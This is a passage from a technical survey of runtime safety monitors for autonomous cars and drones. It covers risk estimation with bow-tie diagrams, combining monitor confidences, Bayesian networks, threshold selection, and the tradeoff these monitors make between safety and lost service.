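Suppose the braking car meets one stopped vehicle an hour. Its camera system normally fails to slow it down in time in 1 per cent of cases, but this rises to 10 per cent when the anomaly detector has raised an alarm. The radar brake fails in 5 per cent of cases.

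| State | Calculation | Crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 1 × 0.01 × 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Alarm | 1 × 0.10 × 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Alarm, and rain raises radar failure to 30% | 1 × 0.10 × 0.30 | 0.03 |

The alarm raises the estimated crash rate tenfold, and the rain's effect on the radar multiplies it by another six. Developers assign each consequence to a severity class and set a maximum acceptable rate for each class. If the limit were 0.01 crashes an hour (far too high for a real car), the car would keep driving after the alarm alone but stop if rain had also weakened the radar.

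### How often does a barrier fail?

The calculation is only as good as its failure probabilities. To estimate them, Hartsell and colleagues simulate scenes that contain a single threat and count how often the barrier fails to stop it. If it fails k times in n scenes with a given condition, such as a blurred camera, they use Laplace's rule of succession:

- P(barrier fails) = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The added numbers keep the estimate above zero. A barrier that never failed in 300 scenes would get a failure probability of 1 in 302, or about 0.3 per cent.

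The simulated car's controller depends on seven monitor outputs. Six are yes-or-no alarms for blur and for blocked pixels in each of three cameras. The seventh is a continuous score from a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder used much as in Cai and Koutsoukos's detector. The six alarms alone have 64 combinations, too many to test one by one, so Hartsell and colleagues estimate the effect of each output separately and combine them:

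- P(works | s₁, …, s_m) = P(works | s₁) × … × P(works | s_m) ÷ P(works)^(m−1)

For example, if the controller works in 90 per cent of scenes overall, 80 per cent with the left camera blurred and 75 per cent with the right camera blurred, the estimated success rate with both blurred is 0.8 × 0.75 ÷ 0.9, or 67 per cent.

The formula treats the monitor outputs as independent, which is doubtful for three cameras on one car, since fog blurs them all. It can also produce probabilities above 1. With the same overall figure of 90 per cent, two favourable conditions at 96 per cent each would give 1.02.

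### Results from simulated drives

Hartsell and colleagues tested the estimates on 46 scenes with varying cloud, rain and standing water. They also brightened or blurred some camera images and blocked parts of others. They compared the number of collisions in each of the 608 resulting runs with the average rate that ReSonAte had estimated for that run.

ReSonAte evaluates its risk estimates by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to what actually happened, so higher (less negative) scores are better. Its estimates scored −709.8, and a single fixed rate for all runs scored −740.7. The fixed rate had an advantage because it was the average of these same runs, which nobody could have known beforehand. If the outcomes are independent, the difference of 30.9 is very strong evidence that the changing estimate fits better. But the difference is spread over 608 outcomes,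 so ReSonAte gave a typical outcome only about 5 per cent more probability than the fixed rate did. The estimates ranked conditions usefully but left most of the variation between runs unexplained.

ReSonAte also overestimated risk when its estimate exceeded one collision a minute. This error is on the cautious side, but it would matter when a car must choose between two bad options.

The average rate in these tests was 0.829 collisions a minute, or about 50 an hour. Someone who drives an hour a day and has one collision in ten years has a rate about 180,000 times lower. Frequent collisions make the method easy to test, but these tests are weak evidence of its accuracy where crashes are rare. A barrier that fails once in 100,000 encounters would almost certainly not fail in 300 simulations, and Laplace's rule would then overstate its failure rate by a factor of about 330. Hartsell and colleagues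 recognise that dangerous combinations are rare in more mature systems and suggest directing simulations towards those combinations.

The risk calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that feed it raised the processing time per cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. At 15 m/s, a car travels almost 3 metres in the extra time. Use of graphics memory rose from 47 to 87 per cent, mostly because of the β-VAE. Hartsell and colleagues also smoothed the displayed risk over 20 estimates. If each cycle takes 0.218 seconds, that average covers more than four seconds, so the displayed risk would not fully reflect a sudden danger until a car at that speed had travelled 65 metres.

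The same approach can show whether a response is working. In a preliminary test with a simulated underwater vehicle, one thruster lost power and the estimated chance of collision rose to 0.25. The vehicle then redistributed the work among its other thrusters, and the estimate fell to 0.15.

### Confidence in a proof

A bow-tie diagram covers only the threats its designers thought of. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) starts instead from a proof that the system is safe as long as certain assumptions hold. For each assumption, a monitor estimates the probability that it holds now, and a formula combines these probabilities into one. Like ModelPlex, this approach checks a proof's assumptions while the machine runs, but it gives probabilities when the assumptions can't be observed directly.

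The combined number predicts safety only if breaking the assumptions usually leads to trouble. Suppose the engineers could prove safety only for a sensor with no noise at all. The assumption would fail on every trip, and the monitor would raise alarms continually although the vehicle was nearly always safe. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore require safety relevance, which they define for both the model and the assumptions:

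- the model is safety-relevant up to e₁ if, among real runs that it cannot produce, at most a share e₁ are safe
- the assumptions are safety-relevant up to e₂ if, among modelled runs that break them, at most a share e₂ are safe

If both hold, the chance that the system is safe outside the proof's conditions is at most e₁ + e₂.

Each monitor also needs to be calibrated. The expected calibration error counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike, but only overconfidence is dangerous here. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore introduce the conservative calibration error:

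- CCE = the largest value, over all confidence levels p, of p − P(assumption holds | confidence is p)

Suppose an assumption holds in 95 per cent of cases where the monitor's confidence is 0.9, and in 50 per cent where it is 0.6. Confidence minus observed frequency is −0.05 at the first level and 0.10 at the second, so the CCE, which is the largest difference, is 0.10. A monitor with a CCE of zero or less is not overconfident at any level.

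### Multiply or average?

If a safety proof depends on two assumptions holding at once, the monitors' confidences in them can be multiplied, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. The product is exact if the assumptions are independent and the monitors are perfectly calibrated. The alternative is a weighted average, w₁M₁ + w₂M₂, with more weight on the monitor whose output varies less. With equal weights, the same confidences give 0.85. But an equally weighted average also gives 0.5 when one confidence is 1 and the other is 0, even though a confidence of 0 means that an assumption has failed and the proof doesn't apply.

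The mathematical bounds reflect this. Let e₁ and e₂ now be the monitors' largest calibration errors. Under several independence conditions, the expected calibration error of the combined confidence is at most

- product: the larger of 4e₁e₂ and √(Var M₁ × Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂
- weighted average: the larger of e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂ and max(w₁, w₂) + e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂

For two monitors with errors of 0.05 and variances of 0.04, the bound for the product is about 0.14. The bound for the average is about 0.60 with equal weights and can never fall below 0.5, so it guarantees very little.

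The product also has a limit on overconfidence. If the product is x, neither monitor's confidence can be below x, so the chance that both assumptions hold is at least (x − e₁) × (x − e₂), as long as neither factor is negative. With perfect monitors, a product of 0.9 guarantees a chance of at least 0.81, but a product of 0.5 guarantees only 0.25. The guaranteed limit on the CCE is therefore 0.25 even for perfect monitors, and 0.30 for monitors with errors of 0.05. The average has no such limit, because one of the two confidences may be close to zero.

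Two further theorems connect the assumptions to safety. If the combined monitor's expected calibration error for the assumptions is e₃, its error for safety is at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃, where e₁ and e₂ are again the safety-relevance limits. Any bound on its CCE for the assumptions also applies to safety, without requiring safety relevance. This is because the system is proven safe whenever the assumptions hold, so safety is at least as likely as the assumptions holding.

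### A mountain car and an underwater vehicle

Ruchkin and colleagues tested these rules on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. In the mountain car, a standard exercise, an underpowered car must reach a hilltop within 110 steps by first rolling up the opposite slope. The proof assumed that the starting position and sensor noise were within a verified range, and that the car moved as the model predicted. In some of the 2,002 runs, the hill was steeper, which violated the second assumption.

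The other system was an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline. The vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle's position and heading were among those the proof covered. The other checked whether its motion matched the model, which no longer held when a fin jammed, as happened in about a third of the 194 runs.

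The assumptions were fairly relevant. When they failed, the mountain car succeeded in only 18 per cent of cases and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in only 6 per cent.

The table shows how well each score predicted safety. ECE is the expected calibration error. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen safe case gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

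| Score | Car: ECE | Car: CCE | Car: AUC | Underwater: ECE | Underwater: CCE | Underwater: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.316 | 0.796 |
| Motion monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.317 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.184 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.742 | 0.188 | 0.417 | 0.807 |
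| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.143 | 0.829 |
| Bayesian rule | 0.328 | 0.572 | 0.760 | 0.140 | 0.220 | 0.917 |

Every combination separated safe from unsafe cases better than either monitor alone. The product beat the average throughout, as the bounds suggest. Logistic regression and the Bayesian rule learn from recordings of both monitors together, but this extra information did not always help. The Bayesian rule separated the underwater cases best but was the worst calibrated on the mountain car.

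Overconfidence was harder to remove. The researchers recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for it. For the underwater vehicle, the product's CCE fell from 0.184 to −0.080, but its expected calibration error rose from 0.107 to 0.310. For the mountain car, the CCE fell only from 0.180 to 0.176. The motion monitor had become more conservative on average but less conservative when its confidence was above 90 per cent, the range in which a vehicle would normally keep using its learned controller. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such scores as an early warning, not as the final decision on safety.

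### What each method needs

| | ReSonAte | Confidence composition |
|---|---|---|
| Work beforehand | A list of threats and barriers, and simulations of each barrier | A proof, and a calibrated monitor for each assumption |
| Result | Expected accidents per minute or hour | Probability that the proof applies |
| What it can overlook | A threat missing from the diagram | A danger outside the property that was proved |
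| Main practical obstacle | Too few failures to count | Proofs for complex systems |

I expect the proof to be the harder requirement to meet for a road car. Nobody can yet prove much about a controller that takes camera images as input, and Ruchkin and colleagues' two networks each received a few numbers instead of images. But ReSonAte's simulations have to resemble real traffic closely enough for the failure counts to apply on the road, and there is no proof to rely on if they don't.

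### Failures with a common cause

Both methods multiply probabilities, so both give wrong estimates when failures have a common cause, but the errors run in opposite directions. Suppose two assumptions each hold with probability 0.9, and safety requires both. Their product is 0.81. If they always fail together, the true probability is 0.9, so the product overstates the risk. Suppose instead that two barriers each fail with probability 0.1, and a crash requires both to fail. The product is 0.01. If they always fail together, the true probability is 0.1, so the product understates the risk by a factor of ten.

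Ruchkin and colleagues say that treating assumptions as independent gives a conservative estimate unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. When two assumptions must both hold, however, a shared cause of failure makes the estimate conservative. Their warning does apply when either assumption would be enough, for example when a system needs only one of two sensors to work.

ReSonAte can allow for a common cause that the car measures. In the earlier example, the 30 per cent radar failure rate already took account of rain. The difficulty returns when the car doesn't know whether it is raining. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of rain, in which the camera barrier fails in 10 per cent of encounters and the radar in 30. In dry weather they fail in 1 and 5 per cent. With one threat an hour, the true crash rate is

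- 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00345 an hour

When the state is unknown, Hartsell and colleagues' formula averages the barriers before the top event separately from those after it. This gives 0.019 × 0.075, or about 0.0014 an hour, which is less than half the true rate. Their experiments were not affected because ReSonAte received the weather as a known input, but developers who use the formula should average over the whole chain instead.

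Assuming that sensors fail independently can greatly reduce the testing needed, as with the separate sensing subsystems that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety methods behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians, which gives estimated failure rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that two or more miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the complete system as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate.

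But suppose one encounter in 10,000 happens in conditions that blind two of the sensors at once. This alone makes the failure rate nine times higher than the calculated one, and there is a 90 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 encounters would happen in such conditions. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and their full method includes a separate study of dependent performance.

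*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) suggests where such common causes come from. It sorts camera, lidar and radar faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, which have several causes acting together. For example, temperature can shift the calibration of both lidar and radar, and water or dust can impair radar as well as optical sensors. Previous studies and datasets focused on weather and paid much less attention to internal and combined faults. The paper's toolkit adds 94 kinds of simulated fault to recorded data at four levels of severity. Developers could use it to see which barriers fail together, although the result depends on which faults they choose to combine.

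### Networks of causes

A Bayesian network handles common causes more generally. It represents each fault, condition and alarm as a node, with arrows from causes to effects and a table giving the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes.

Suppose the camera lens is dirty on 1 per cent of trips. A blur detector raises an alarm on 90 per cent of those trips and on 5 per cent of the others. After an alarm, the probability of a dirty lens is

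- 0.01 × 0.90 ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 15 per cent

If a second detector with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and the two err independently, the probability rises to 77 per cent. If the second detector always agrees with the first, perhaps because low sun causes the same errors in both, its alarm adds no information and the probability stays at 15 per cent. A network with a node for low sun can distinguish these cases if its probability table is correct.

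*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) builds such a network for the object detector of a self-parking car. It starts with a fault tree, which breaks a hazard such as hitting a hidden pedestrian into its possible causes, and turns each event in the tree into a node. During driving, the system enters the current weather, light and speed into the network, along with the detector's uncertainty from dropout sampling, and calculates a confidence score and its variance.

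Experts supply the initial probability tables, and the work is a proof of concept that does not measure how well the score predicts accidents. The researchers used simulations to learn the limits of the operational design domain, and one result suggests that the method needs such a test. For fast driving in very heavy rain, one pair of learned rules accepts visibility of up to 2,615 metres and rejects anything clearer, the reverse of what one would expect.

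### Adding time

An ordinary Bayesian network keeps no record of earlier readings, so it treats a momentary dip in battery voltage the same as a voltage that has been low for a minute. A dynamic Bayesian network accounts for earlier readings by repeating the whole network for each time step, but it soon becomes very large.

In *Beyond Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, Kulkarni and Schumann handle time with a separate program, R2U2, which checks formulas in a temporal logic much like the signal temporal logic described earlier. In their model of a drone's electric motor, the voltage sometimes drops out for up to 30 seconds, so R2U2 reports a low battery to the Bayesian network only if the voltage has stayed below 21 volts for 30 seconds. To ignore dips of up to 15 minutes, R2U2 needs memory for only 90 numbers, while a dynamic Bayesian network would need 90 copies of the network.

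R2U2 can also check how the network's probabilities change over time. A worn bearing and a faulty winding both eventually make a motor overheat and draw too much current, so the network gives both faults a high probability. If only the bearing fault had a high probability for some time before both did, R2U2 identifies the bearing as the cause.

For requirements about the near future, R2U2 can return "true", "false" or "maybe". If a drone must reach 300 feet within 20 seconds, the result is "maybe" while it still has time to get there. That result can justify continuing a flight that would be aborted if the result were "false".

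A fast vehicle can travel several metres while it waits to see whether an alarm persists. A filter that ignored any alarm shorter than half a second would leave the braking car with 7.5 metres less road in which to stop.

R2U2's formulas need thresholds, and He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, obtain them from SYSAI, a statistical tool that tests a system in simulation before use. Their example is a drone that taxis along a runway, guided by a network that estimates its position from a wing-mounted camera. Each simulated run takes about three minutes, so SYSAI chooses the most informative tests, especially near the boundary between success and failure. R2U2 then enforces the results on board. Some of its rules are:

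- the starting position and heading must lie in a region from which the aircraft is expected to stay within 40 feet of the centre line
- an aircraft already near the right edge must not point further right for more than 10 seconds
- the system may operate only between 9 am and 2.30 pm
- the system must not switch back and forth between components too often

The time limit arose because the network had been trained on images taken at 9 am, and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow on the runway unexpectedly caused errors.

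R2U2 could switch between two networks before resorting to the fallback. The network that was more accurate overall failed when dirt covered certain parts of the lens, so in those cases R2U2 selected the other, which was less sensitive to dirt. This lets the system keep working where a simple alarm would have stopped it.

Other switching rules seem weaker. One network was more accurate to the left of the centre line and the other to the right, so R2U2 switches between them based on the aircraft's position. But the active network estimates that position, so if it places the aircraft on the wrong side of the line, R2U2 may select the wrong network. He and Schumann add satellite navigation as another source, though they treat its readings as unverified. They don't report how many departures from the runway the complete monitor prevents.

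### From the chance of a crash to the choice of action

ReSonAte updates the likelihood of a collision while the car is driving, but not its severity. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) combines the probability of a collision with its severity. The probability reflects the car's uncertainty about where other road users are, so even a near miss carries some risk. A planner that minimises this risk keeps a larger distance from other road users when its estimates of their positions are poor.

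Accounting for the severity of a collision can change which manoeuvre is safer. Suppose one manoeuvre has a 1 per cent chance of a collision at 3 m/s and another has a 0.5 per cent chance of one at 12 m/s. If severity grows with the square of the speed, the risks are 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 and 0.005 × 144 = 0.72. The second manoeuvre carries eight times the risk, although it is half as likely to cause a collision.

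*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) notes that perception failures are too frequent for a car to use a fallback each time. Its monitor uses the detected failure to build a plausible version of the real scene, then estimates how dangerous the car's current plan would be in that scene. It raises an alarm only if the failure poses a significant risk to that plan.

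Few systems use such estimates to make decisions. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025), an essay on software that adjusts itself while running, finds that estimated risk has been largely ignored in that field and argues for weighing it alongside cost and benefit. A car, for example, would compare the risk of driving on with the risk of a fallback such as an emergency stop. If driving on carries an estimated risk of 0.03 crashes an hour, two more minutes carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of a crash. If an emergency stop in traffic has a 1-in-500 chance of an equally severe collision from behind, the car should drive on to a lay-by two minutes away.

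## How well do monitors work when tested, and what do they cost in lost service?

A car that weighs the risk of driving on against the risk of stopping has to know how far to trust its monitors, and only tests can establish that. The tests must count needless stops as well as missed dangers. The four researchers who simulated the perfect OOD monitor also proposed measures for this purpose. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, compare a system with its monitor, the same system without it, and an ideal system whose network is always right. Each version gets a safety score and a mission score for what happens after each input. Averaged over the test inputs, the differences are:

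- safety gain (SG) = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- residual hazard (RH) = safety with a perfect network − safety with the monitor
- availability cost (AC) = mission progress without the monitor − mission progress with it

The first two add up to the hazard of the unmonitored network. The safety gain can be negative, since rejecting an output sometimes increases the hazard.

The simplest way to score a monitor treats every wrong output as equally dangerous and every needless rejection as an equal loss of service. Safety gain (SG) is then the share of all images on which the monitor rejects a wrong output, residual hazard (RH) is the share on which it accepts a wrong output, and availability cost is the share on which it rejects a correct one. Recall, the share of wrong outputs that the monitor rejects, is SG ÷ (SG + RH).

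### Three monitors on a runway approach

Dario and colleagues used this simple version to test monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They took synthetic images from LARD, a public dataset, and discarded the 36 per cent of its 12,212 training images that lay outside the operational design domain they had defined. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, drew an extra box, or drew a box that matched the runway too loosely.

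Three monitors checked each image in series:

1. The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of a normal approach, such as a distance of at most 3 nautical miles.
2. The OOD monitor rejected images whose brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) or amount of edges was extreme by the standards of the training images.
3. The OMS monitor, of the same kind as Outside-the-Box, rejected outputs when values in the network's last layer fell outside the ranges that correct detections had produced in training.

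The last column of the table gives the error rate among the images a monitor accepts. It is calculated from the other columns as RH / (1 − SG − AC), where the denominator is the share of images accepted.

| Monitors | SG | RH | AC | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
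| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors cut the residual hazard (the share of all images where a wrong output was accepted) almost in half, from 0.202 to 0.105, but they also rejected correct outputs for 31.1 per cent of all images. They accepted 59.2 per cent of outputs, and 17.7 per cent of those were wrong (0.105 ÷ 0.592), only slightly less than the 20.2 per cent that were wrong without monitors.

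The two results are compatible because residual hazard falls whenever a monitor rejects anything. The three monitors rejected 40.8 per cent of the images and caught 48 per cent of the errors, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41 per cent. If every rejection leads to a safe alternative, such as a pilot who takes over, the drop in residual hazard is a real benefit. It does little for anyone who has to rely on an accepted output, because accepted outputs are wrong almost as often as outputs in general.

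Most of the monitors' success in singling out the network's errors came from the OMS monitor. The network was wrong on about 38 per cent of the images that monitor rejected, compared with 22 per cent for each of the others, which is barely above the network's overall error rate. The network was nearly as accurate outside its operational design domain as inside it.

The availability cost could be lower than 0.311 in service, because out-of-domain images made up a fifth of the test set and an aircraft on a normal approach would produce few of them. Dario and colleagues also kept the OOD monitor basic because they wanted to illustrate a method. Even so, they conclude that their monitors leave too little availability for deployment in safety-critical systems.

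### Corrupted images

Next they altered the test images with five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity, making 15 more test sets. The ODD monitor couldn't detect these changes because the recorded position and attitude stayed the same.

With mild Gaussian noise, which imitates a faulty sensor, the network was wrong on 31.9 per cent of images. The OOD monitor caught all of these errors (SG 0.319, RH 0), but it rejected about 99.8 per cent of all images, including almost all of the 68.1 per cent that the network got right (AC 0.679). In the heaviest fog, the monitor rejected about 95 per cent of images, although the network was right on 71 per cent.

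Dario and colleagues find such rejection rates acceptable because the conditions are rare. A stronger reason to accept them in fog is that their operational design domain excludes fog. The rates are harder to justify for noise, because a slightly noisy camera would disable the landing system for the whole approach.

The OMS monitor had the opposite weakness. It caught only about 6 per cent of the network's errors under the heaviest noise, when the network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of images. The monitor relied on evidence from inside the network, which the noise had also disturbed.

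When images were distorted to imitate frosted glass at medium severity, the network was wrong on 38.6 per cent of them. The OOD and OMS monitors together rejected about a third of the images, but the network was wrong on 40.8 per cent of those they accepted, slightly worse than with no monitor.

### Choosing the threshold

Research on monitors often omits these tradeoffs and reports only the AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well a score separates safe cases from unsafe ones. The AUC averages over all possible thresholds, but a vehicle has to use a particular one.

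*EvoEye* (2026) shows how much a monitor's detection rate depends on its alarm threshold. Its monitor, FusionMonitor, uses outputs from a driving system's perception, prediction, planning and control software to predict a crash within the next three seconds. In simulated motorway traffic with vehicles cutting in, FusionMonitor had an AUC of 0.87. It flagged 47 per cent of dangerous frames with the threshold set for false alarms on 5 per cent of safe frames, and 18 per cent with it set for false alarms on 1 per cent. A simple rule based on the time to collision had an AUC of 0.71 and flagged no dangerous frames at the 1 per cent setting.

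Developers also have to set the threshold before they know what the vehicle will meet. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024), the researchers tested how much this matters with 24 image-classifier monitors and nine threats. The threats were new kinds of object, altered images and adversarial attacks. For each pairing they chose the threshold using one of four sets of data:

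- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and examples of the threat to come
- ordinary images and examples of the other eight threats
- ordinary images and examples of all nine

They then tested the monitor on new ordinary images mixed with new examples of the threat. Thresholds worked best when developers set them using examples of that threat alone. Performance dropped without those examples, and examples of other threats did not make up for it. Adding examples of the other eight threats removed the advantage of having the right one, because the tested threat then made up too few of the examples to influence the threshold. The statistical tests compare rankings, so they don't measure how large the loss was.

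Dang and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations may not show how well monitors perform against unknown threats, because many of those evaluations in effect assumed the threat was known. A developer who has examples of a threat would normally train the network on them anyway.

The formula for choosing the threshold can fail too. Dang and colleagues first used the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR ÷ (P + R). In 116 of 864 trials, the chosen threshold rejected every test image. If 80 per cent of the tuning images are errors, rejecting every image gives a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and a high F1 of 0.89. The geometric mean of recall and the share of correct outputs accepted avoids this problem because it is zero when a monitor accepts nothing. For developers who can't anticipate the threat, the researchers recommend choosing the threshold with this measure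 and only ordinary images.

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that automates such choices and comes with 19 published monitors, 9 datasets and 15 networks. A developer can ask, for example, for the monitor that best detects blurred images while still accepting at least 70 per cent of ordinary ones. The tool lists results separately for each kind of unusual input, which matters because an average can hide large differences between them. On a network that reads handwritten digits, the monitor GradNorm was the best at detecting noise, with an AUC of 0.89. For images with inverted colours its AUC was 0, so it rated practically all of them as more normal than the ordinary digits.

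### When danger is rare

A good threshold still leaves the difficulty that real dangers are rare. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor has a recall of 98 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. In a million frames:

- dangerous frames: 100, of which the monitor flags 98
- safe frames: 999,900, of which it flags 9,999
- precision: 98 ÷ (98 + 9,999) = 0.97 per cent

About one in a hundred of the monitor's alarms is real, but its precision would be 99 per cent on a test set with equal numbers of dangerous and safe frames.

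The table gives the precision for lower false-alarm rates with the same recall, for a camera that delivers ten frames a second.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per hour | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 360 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 0.36 | 91% |

For half the alarms to be real, a monitor's false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the rate of danger. Monitors in published tests rarely come near this. In *EvoEye*'s second setting, a junction without traffic lights, 8.7 per cent of the test frames were dangerous, and FusionMonitor's precision was 79 per cent at the stricter threshold. If one frame in 10,000 were dangerous and nothing else changed, its precision would be about half a per cent. Lin and colleagues' precision figures for simulated cars would also fall on roads where danger was rarer.

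Whether a monitor's low precision matters depends on how the vehicle responds to an alarm. Briefly easing off the accelerator 360 times an hour might be tolerable, but making 360 emergency stops an hour would not be.

### Runs of frames and warning time

The calculation treats frames as separate events, but both dangers and false alarms come in runs. If a dangerous episode lasts three seconds, or 30 frames, one dangerous frame in 10,000 means one episode about every eight hours. A low sun may cause a hundred false alarms in a row but only one interruption. For passengers, the number of interruptions per hour is more informative than the share of frames with false alarms.

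*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses recorded drives to test monitors that predict whether a planned path will lead to a collision. When limited to one false alarm every two minutes, the monitors missed about half of the collision episodes. They detected 71 to 84 per cent when allowed one false alarm every 30 seconds.

Runs of similar frames also make results less certain than the number of images suggests. For one driving system, the best monitor had a precision of 63 per cent at the threshold that found half the collisions. Resampling whole scenes instead of single frames gave a 95 per cent confidence interval from 41 to 88 per cent. The 150 test scenes contain about 50 minutes of driving, so they could not confirm a rate as low as one false alarm an hour. (Proving very low failure rates takes far more data still.)

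Developers often suppress brief false alarms by requiring several warnings in a row, and *EvoEye* measured how this affects crash detection. On the motorway, with the 5 per cent threshold, an autoencoder-based monitor called SelfOracle detected 97.3 per cent of crashes when one warning was enough, but only 12.0 per cent when ten consecutive warnings (about half a second) were required. FusionMonitor's detection rate fell from 81.3 to 34.7 per cent.

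SelfOracle's first figure is less impressive than it looks, because random warnings could also produce a high score. Each crash in that test had about 59 dangerous frames, so a monitor that flagged 5 per cent of frames at random would flag at least one of them in 95 per cent of crashes. Requiring a run of warnings removes these chance detections, so the lower figures obtained that way are better evidence of what the monitors can detect.

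Waiting for repeated warnings before acting can also be fatal. In one simulated encounter described in *AutoAgent0* (2026), a car's monitor would slow it down only after three consecutive warnings. The warnings stopped before reaching three in a row, and the car hit a pedestrian.

The warning has to come early enough for the response as well. With three consecutive warnings required, FusionMonitor's mean lead time was between 2.0 and 2.5 seconds, depending on the setting. The braking car of the earlier examples has a 0.5-second delay and brakes at 6 m/s². Approaching a stationary obstacle, it needs a warning of at least

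- 0.5 + speed ÷ 12 seconds

before the collision would occur. At 15 m/s that is 1.75 seconds, and the warning is early enough. At 25 m/s (90 km/h) it is about 2.6 seconds, and an average warning comes too late. A vehicle that cuts in is itself moving, so the car may need less time. The averages also leave out every crash that the monitor missed.

### From stored images to a moving vehicle

Tests on stored images can't show what happens after an alarm. Ferreira and colleagues cite research in which simulated driving revealed safety violations that tests on stored data had missed. Studies that score the same monitor with both kinds of test show the size of the difference most clearly.

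Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor on a simulated car that meets a pedestrian stepping out from between parked vehicles. In 53 runs, they added faults such as smoke, sun flare or missing pixels to the camera images. The monitor checked the image contrast and looked for objects that appeared suddenly in front of the car, and any alarm stopped the car.

| Method of scoring | SG | RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
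| Detection errors, frame by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

When tested on individual frames, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors and needlessly rejected only 6.5 per cent of frames. In simulated driving, it prevented half of the accidents, apparently four out of eight, but the car lost 80 per cent of its driving time. This loss was so much higher because a single false alarm ended the run, so a car that could set off again would lose less. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which makes the safety result look better than it would with realistic braking.

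A monitor's rejections can do harm, as in a second case, where a drone had to choose a place for an emergency landing. The monitor removed about 80 per cent of the hazard when judged on its ability to reject unsafe landing zones, but about a third when judged on the safety of the place where the drone came down. When the monitor rejected every candidate, the drone opened its parachute wherever it was, so rejecting a safe zone could make it land somewhere more dangerous.

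Recent closed-loop comparisons also find that greater safety can come with worse service. *AutoAgent0* added several safeguards to one driving network and ran it on 160 simulated routes, many with unusual hazards. The network alone successfully completed 63.8 per cent of them. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent with braking based on the RSS distance rules, 48.8 per cent with a controller that adjusted speed along the planned path, and 46.3 per cent with a monitor of the network's uncertainty.

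These safeguards may have performed worse than they would in a real design, because their commands took effect only if they scored higher than the network's own plan on a scale that also rewards progress. In one run, the RSS rule required braking as animals crossed the road, but the network's plan scored higher and the car hit the animals.

In a separate test, a rule-based check of each planned path cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route. The share of successful routes also fell, from 63.4 to 60.0 per cent, because a car that rejected a dangerous plan often could only brake. More accurate detection of the surroundings reduced collisions to 0.050 per route and raised success to 74.0 per cent. The full system also uses a model that interprets images and text to choose an alternative manoeuvre, such as reversing or driving round an obstacle. This raised success to 83.4 per cent, but collisions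 rose again to 0.145 per route, because a car can hit something as it moves past an obstacle.

That last step is far too slow for use on real roads. The model typically took more than four seconds to answer, and the simulator was paused while it did. In that time, a real car moving at 15 m/s would have travelled over 60 metres.

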